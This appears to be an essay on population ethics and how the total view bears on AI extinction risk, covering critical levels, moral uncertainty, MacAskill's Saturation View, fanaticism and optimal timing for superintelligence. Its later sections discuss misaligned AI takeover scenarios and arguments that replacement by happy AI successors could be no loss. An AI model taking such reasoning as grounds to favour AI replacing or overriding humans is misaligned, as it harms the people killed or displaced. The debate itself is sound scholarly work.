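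In a large enough universe, the rival views may differ less than they appear to. Adding a person at wellbeing w to N people whose average is m changes the average by (w − m)/(N + 1). When N is huge and our choices affect relatively few people, ranking options by the average therefore gives nearly the same results as a critical-level view with the level at m. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves this convergence for a wide range of theories and argues that real background populations may be large enough for it to matter. If m is low, even someone who holds the average view may have reason to want a vast future population.

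### What to do without knowing which theory is true

MacAskill responds to the disagreement among philosophers by spreading his confidence over several theories. The method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts: estimate how likely each theory is to be true, multiply by the value it assigns to an option, and add up the results. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), show how this produces a low critical level. Suppose you give the total view a probability of 40 percent and a critical-level view with c = 10 a probability of 10 percent. Together they contribute the following to the expected value of a life at w:

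0.4w + 0.1(w − 10) = 0.5(w − 2)

That is the same as giving 50 percent to a single view with a critical level of 2. MacAskill arrives at a "low but positive critical level" by mixing the total view in this way with views that set a higher critical level.

Someone may have half their confidence in the total view and half in average, variable-value and person-affecting theories. Greaves and Ord argue that these other theories have less influence as populations grow. On the total view, the stakes in a choice about extinction rise in proportion to the number of future people. The theories that might rank the riskier option higher do so by an amount that stays below some fixed limit. So with enough future people, even a small probability for the total view decides the choice.

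In their illustration, humanity has an expected million years left, with 7 billion people born per century. Everyone alive could give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime wellbeing, a loss equivalent to 7 million lives, to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, the gain is 70 trillion future lives ÷ 100,000, or 700 million lives. A person-affecting theory counts only the loss. Someone unsure which of the two is right should therefore accept the sacrifice if they think the total view is at least about one percent as likely as the person-affecting theory.

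This result depends on a common scale for comparing the theories, and it isn't obvious that one exists. Greaves and Ord assume that both theories put the same value on a benefit to someone already alive. If the scales are adjusted to give each theory equal influence, they find that the total view may or may not win in practice. They also leave out theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, including Bader's, and so leave out Setiya's parity-based defence of neutrality. If you give enough weight to a very high critical level, the same reasoning can count against a large future.

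Another uncomfortable result is that the method leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion even for people who think the conclusion is probably false. Greaves and Ord reply that this result is less implausible than the original conclusion, since the difference in value between A and Z is modest on most other theories but enormous on the total view. Still, they have some sympathy with readers who would take it as a reason to reject the method.

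### The Saturation View

By 2026 MacAskill was looking for a different theory. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that he wrote in April and plans to develop into a paper with Christian Tarsney, lists four implications of the total view that he finds very unintuitive:

1. **The Very Repugnant Conclusion.** Ten billion people at −100, together with more than 20 trillion at 0.1, would be better than ten billion at 100.
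2. **Extreme fanaticism.** A tiny chance of a sufficiently vast good, with terrible suffering otherwise, would be better than the certainty of a very large good.
3. **Infinite populations.** Infinitely many people at 2 have the same total as infinitely many at 1, although the first world seems better.
4. **Monoculture.** With fixed resources, no future would be better than one that consists of endless copies of whichever few beings turn resources into wellbeing most efficiently.

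In *The Saturation View*, the forum post that announced the draft, MacAskill (2026) calls the proposal probably the best idea he has ever had, from a purely intellectual perspective. The proposal starts from the fourth problem. He thinks a world with a wide range of excellent lives is better than one where everyone lives the same excellent life, even if the copies are slightly happier. Most of us would rather live through many wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever. Paolo Lammens replies that we dislike the repetition because we can't help imagining boredom, even though the wellbeing figures already account for it.

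In the draft's simplified model, experiences come in nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. An experience adds intensity to its own cell and usually to neighbouring ones, in proportion to its wellbeing. A saturation function then turns the positive intensity x of each cell into value:

φ(x) = x/(x + 1)

An intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75 and an intensity of 99 gives 0.99. Each cell's value stays below 1, so a world's total value stays below 9. Copies of a single type can contribute to at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6 however many there are. The same function applies to suffering, but the result counts as negative.

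Eight of the nine types are always clearly good or clearly bad, and only the central one can be barely positive. World A contains 10⁴⁹ experiences of each of the eight types, all at a wellbeing of 10, and is worth almost 9. Raising them all slightly and adding 10¹⁰⁰ experiences at 0.001 is an improvement, so the counterpart of the first step holds. The levelling step fails because it would destroy nearly all the variety. A world of barely positive experiences can contain only the central type and is worth less than 1.

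MacAskill therefore rejects dominance addition and non-anti-egalitarianism, two of the premises he called close to indisputable four years earlier. He replaces them with versions that apply only when the types of experience stay the same, and these do not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that barely positive experiences cover only a small part of the grid. Lammens calls this assumption an ad hoc patch and thinks it just as plausible that mediocre lives are more varied. MacAskill answers that some experiences, such as creative insight, can't be barely positive. But he also says that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is one of his reasons for building the theory this way, so the theory can't count as independent evidence that the conclusion is false.

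The theory doesn't avoid every version of the conclusion either. MacAskill prefers to apply the function to experiences rather than whole lives, partly because the theory would otherwise favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones. But a life can combine great joys with almost equally great suffering and be barely worth living overall, and a large enough population with such lives may still rank above A. MacAskill doesn't find this version repugnant and is commissioning research on whether other people do.

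When x is small, x/(x + 1) is almost equal to x, so an intensity of 0.001 gives a value of 0.000999. If it takes trillions upon trillions of near-copies to bend the curve noticeably, adding up wellbeing gives nearly the right answer in any ordinary situation. The full theory would also have trillions of trillions of types or more, each reaching only a tiny part of the whole, so unrelated people would rarely affect each other's value. The ancient Egyptians would matter to our choices only if we were about to create lives very like theirs. MacAskill compares totalism to Newtonian mechanics, which works well until conditions become extreme. His earlier claim that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good would hold approximately for modest populations and fail for enormous ones with little variety.

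### When suffering hardly counts

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory is that the same curve applies to suffering. Suppose the negative intensity in a cell is already 99. One more unit of similar suffering lowers the value of the world by only about 0.0001, whereas the first unit lowered it by 0.5. One barely positive experience at 0.005, in an otherwise empty cell, would more than make up for the added suffering. So in a world that already contains enough torture of a certain kind, more torture plus one faintly pleasant experience can be an improvement.

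Tobias Häberli, replying to MacAskill, points out that similar torture elsewhere doesn't make torture any less bad for the victim. With a limit on badness, how much the torture matters would also depend on facts we can't discover, such as what distant aliens have felt. MacAskill could set the limit so high that only astronomical numbers of near-copies would produce such cases. But Häberli says the Repugnant Conclusion also needs astronomical numbers, and MacAskill still counts it against the total view.

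The alternative is to let the disvalue of suffering add up without limit while the value of happiness has an upper limit. Each victim would count in full, but some number of barely negative lives would outweigh any amount of bliss, and a tiny chance of enough suffering could override everything else. MacAskill argues that any theory with a limit on badness has a similar problem if we maximise expected value. Someone unsure whether the universe is empty or already full of suffering could have reason to accept a trillion more suffering lives if it is full for the sake of one barely positive life if it is empty.

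## What the total view changes about extinction risk from AI

Suppose a safety programme cuts the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point. Among the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 80 million lives in expectation. If 8 trillion more people would live later, the total view counts another 80 billion lives saved, which makes the programme about a thousand times as valuable as it is to someone who counts only the living. But 80 million is already more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year, so the two ways of counting disagree only about programmes too expensive to be justified by saving 80 million lives.

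The total view does change the verdict on Setiya's choice between saving a million people today and cutting extinction risk by one in a million. In expectation, the cut saves 8 million future lives but only 8,000 living people. Someone who counts only the living should therefore save the million, while a utilitarian who counts everyone should cut the risk and let them die. The utilitarian's verdict switches to cutting the risk when the future population reaches about a trillion.

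### Tiny chances of vast goods

Many people distrust this reasoning because it seems to lead to fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of a vast good over the certainty of a large one. The total view doesn't imply fanaticism by itself, since it ranks outcomes, not gambles. But if we also maximise expected value, fanaticism follows, because total wellbeing has no upper limit. For any probability p, however small, a chance p of creating more than 1/p times as many equally good lives has a higher expected value than creating the smaller number for certain.

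In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The arithmetic works if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Häggström was very uneasy at the thought of politicians taking the claim literally.

In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that high stakes don't make an argument fanatical if the probabilities are ordinary. He thinks MacAskill is talking about something like a 1 percent chance of affecting the far future, not 0.000001 percent. AI risk also combines high stakes with ordinary probabilities. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent,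 depending on the question.

The total view's case for reducing extinction risk from AI works better for a government than for an individual. The risk may be 5 percent while a single donor can change it by only one in a billion. Still, if many donors together can lower the risk noticeably, it would be odd for each to ignore their share because it is small.

An upper limit on value blocks fanaticism more directly. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 100, and we can have an outcome worth 50 for certain. A gamble that succeeds with probability p, and otherwise yields nothing, is worth at most 100p, so the certain outcome is better whenever p is below one half. MacAskill's Saturation View includes such a limit, and Forethought presents it as a principled response to fanaticism. If the value added by each extra life falls noticeably only far beyond 8 trillion lives, the limit hardly changes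 the figure of 80 billion.

### Whether the future would be good

All these sums assume that future lives are good on balance. If they were bad on balance, extinction would be better on the total view. MacAskill discusses this in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* and reaches an optimistic conclusion, which Plant calls speculative.

MacAskill's main argument, as *Present day good intentions aren't sufficient* explains, is that a near-perfect future is much more likely than a near-worst one because most people try to improve their own lives and the lives of people close to them, while few try to make others suffer. He accepts that the worst possible world is further below zero in value than the best is above it, but thinks the difference in likelihood matters more.

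The argument is weakest where suffering is a by-product of what people want. People can run a factory farm, for example, without wanting chickens to suffer. The same post objects that our predictions may be almost useless after thousands or millions of years of social and technological change. We also learn little about the many futures in between by comparing the best future with the worst. Good intentions give us some reason to expect good lives for those with power, but less reason to expect them for animals or digital minds that people create to do their work.

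MacAskill also points to the decline of slavery, poverty and child mortality. Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, answers that these trends may show only that bad things are becoming rarer. On the total view, removing something bad raises the total as much as adding an equal good, but removing bad things alone can't take the total above zero.

Vinding's main objection is that perhaps no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. If one in a thousand of 8 trillion future people lived in constant torment, there would be 8 billion such lives. A totalist would weigh them against the happiness of the rest, but Vinding questions whether that happiness could make up for them. He calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem".

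Vinding also re-examines the 2022 study in *Cognition* that MacAskill cites as evidence that people value happy lives as much as they disvalue unhappy ones. On average, participants thought a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one for its existence to be better than its non-existence. In a pilot with 172 people, the researchers asked how many happy people a new world would need if it also contained ten who suffered. The median answer was a hundred for each sufferer. One of the researchers replied to Vinding that the wording made a surprisingly large difference, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single study.

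One can give suffering extra weight and still allow enough good to outweigh it. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bad things should count 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. If good and bad lives are equally intense, the future is good on balance only if fewer than one life in five is bad at a weight of 4, or fewer than one in eleven at a weight of 10.

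On the strictest suffering-focused views, no share of suffering is small enough for happiness to outweigh it. These views are fanatical in their own way when applied to gambles, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a single life of torment would take priority over any amount of happiness. They don't clearly favour letting AI replace us, since an AI civilisation could contain vast suffering too.

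### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures* is a series of essays in which MacAskill argues that longtermists may have concentrated too much on survival. It uses a simple model:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. F is how good we should expect the future to be if we do, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill illustrates with 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F, figures he says are close to his own views. Multiplying them gives an expected value of 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 100 percent would bring it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival.

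| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The two gains are equal when S and F are equal, so the argument fails for anyone who thinks AI will probably kill us. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* acknowledges this.

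The total view tends to make F low. If value grows with the number of good lives, a paradise confined to Earth is worth very little compared with a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* recalls that MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1 percent of its potential. So although the total view makes extinction a great loss, it can make the gap between a mediocre future and the best one larger than the gap between extinction and a mediocre future.

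Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) gives another reason not to value survival at the average rate. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The average F is 10 percent. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that our world is badly run, and the expected F falls to 1.9 percent. A future saved from extinction may be worse than average because a world that needs saving probably has other problems.

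The 36-to-1 ratio compares the sizes of the two problems, not how much good a dollar does when spent on each. MacAskill isn't confident that we can do much about the larger problem, flourishing. A single company can pay for research into keeping AI under control, but rules for AI rights or the settlement of space need governments to agree. He claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

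### If AI takes over

MacAskill's book treats an AI takeover separately from extinction because the AI would still exist and could carry on a civilisation. But *Better Futures* assigns roughly zero value to futures in which misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) takes over. It adds in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could still reach a near-best future if those systems had the right values.

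These positions are compatible, because on the total view the loss depends on what the successors experience. Suppose humanity would have had 8 trillion future lives, each with a wellbeing of 60, for a total of 480 trillion. If unconscious machines take over, all of that value is lost. If the successors are 80 trillion digital minds with a wellbeing of 6 each, their total is also 480 trillion and the future is no worse. If their wellbeing is 10 each, the takeover improves the future, and the gain far exceeds the loss to the 8 billion people it kills. If most of them suffer, the result could be worse than an empty universe.

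A totalist can't easily leave digital minds out of the count. Bostrom's largest estimate of the lives at stake in settling the stars assumed that those lives would run on computers, and an AI civilisation might use the same stars to run minds of the same kind. A totalist who relies on such estimates to argue that extinction is astronomically bad therefore has less reason to fear a takeover by AIs that live well.

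It would be rash to rely on this, because nobody knows whether AIs that took over would be conscious, and their goals might have nothing to do with wellbeing. Forethought considers it very unlikely, from many moral perspectives, that a future under misaligned AI would have exactly zero value. But it also describes a future with nothing of value, in which AIs without feelings spread through space making something like paperclips.

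Such a takeover could be worse than ordinary extinction. Forethought thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. It also estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. A pandemic that killed every human would leave both possibilities open, but an expanding AI could prevent them.

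Setiya rejects this way of comparing successors. City Journal quotes him as writing that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". This could explain why replacement by happier machines would still be a loss to us. But the machines' happiness or suffering could still matter, since animals' pain matters even though they don't share our humanity either.

Häggström uses the term "AI successionists" for people who want AI to replace humanity. A totalist who believes in a right not to be killed can refuse to help them. But the total view still implies that replacement would be better if the successors had enough wellbeing, and many people will count that against the view. Sharing the world with AIs raises hard questions too. MacAskill says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions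 of AI beings would look like.

### Reasons that don't need the total view

Alexander points out that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and thinks saying so is a better way to interest people than asking about their descendants in the year 30,000. Plant agrees that longtermism is neither necessary nor sufficient to make AI a priority. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees in part, arguing that we need longtermism to put existential risk reliably ahead of other causes when we choose between charities. Alexander isn't convinced, because Lifland still ranks AI risk as the most cost-effective cause when he leaves longtermism out, with only animal welfare close to it.

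Jones works out how much people should spend to reduce extinction risk from AI if they care only about themselves. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In his baseline case, AI carries a one-off 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending can lower that risk to 0.5 percent at best, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

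The best amount to spend depends on the assumptions. It averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across 10 million simulations with varying inputs, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In about two thirds, self-interest justified spending at least 1 percent of GDP.

Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises Jones's baseline answer to 29.5 percent. Counting a thousand such generations, or 8 trillion people, in the same equation raises it to about 83 percent. The extra spending would lower the risk only from 0.67 to 0.50 percent, because spending cannot remove the rest. On these assumptions, the total view requires enormous sacrifices for a fairly small further reduction in risk.

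Our attachments give us another reason to care about extinction. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer that might take generations to find, would then lose their point. If he is right, people now alive need humanity to continue in order for their own lives to go well, even if creating happy people has no value in itself.

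This reason doesn't grow in proportion to the future population, since a cancer researcher needs successors but doesn't need 8 trillion of them. Long Now Boston quotes a similar view, that we should care about "the continuation of the human story" and not the number of lives. AI successors might carry on some of our projects, such as mathematics, but they would be little comfort to someone who wanted to cure human cancers.

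### How long to wait for superintelligence

Counting only living people can also make AI risk look more acceptable, because AI might save those people from dying of something else. Jones (2025), in slides from November, considers an AI that brings 10 percent annual growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, on which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should accept a 33 percent risk. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less. But if AI would also halve mortality, the acceptable risk in this second case rises to about 25 percent.

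Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

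(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The same calculation would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy ignores how the years are shared out, so the 97 percent figure is a poor guide to acceptable risk. Bostrom's later models allow for discounting the future, risk aversion and extra concern for the worst off. In these models, the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

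Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want, and says nothing about their consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. People who reject the total view can share this demand.

In Bostrom's formula, the best delay before launching the AI depends heavily on the choice of theory. Suppose the risk at launch is 20 percent today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. If only existing people count, the best delay is about eight months, when the risk is still almost 19 percent, because waiting longer lets too many of them die of other causes. For a totalist, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year and an AI catastrophe would destroy all future value, the best delay is about 29 years,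 when the risk at launch is just under 1 percent. If the AI's own descendants would live good lives, the totalist should wait less.
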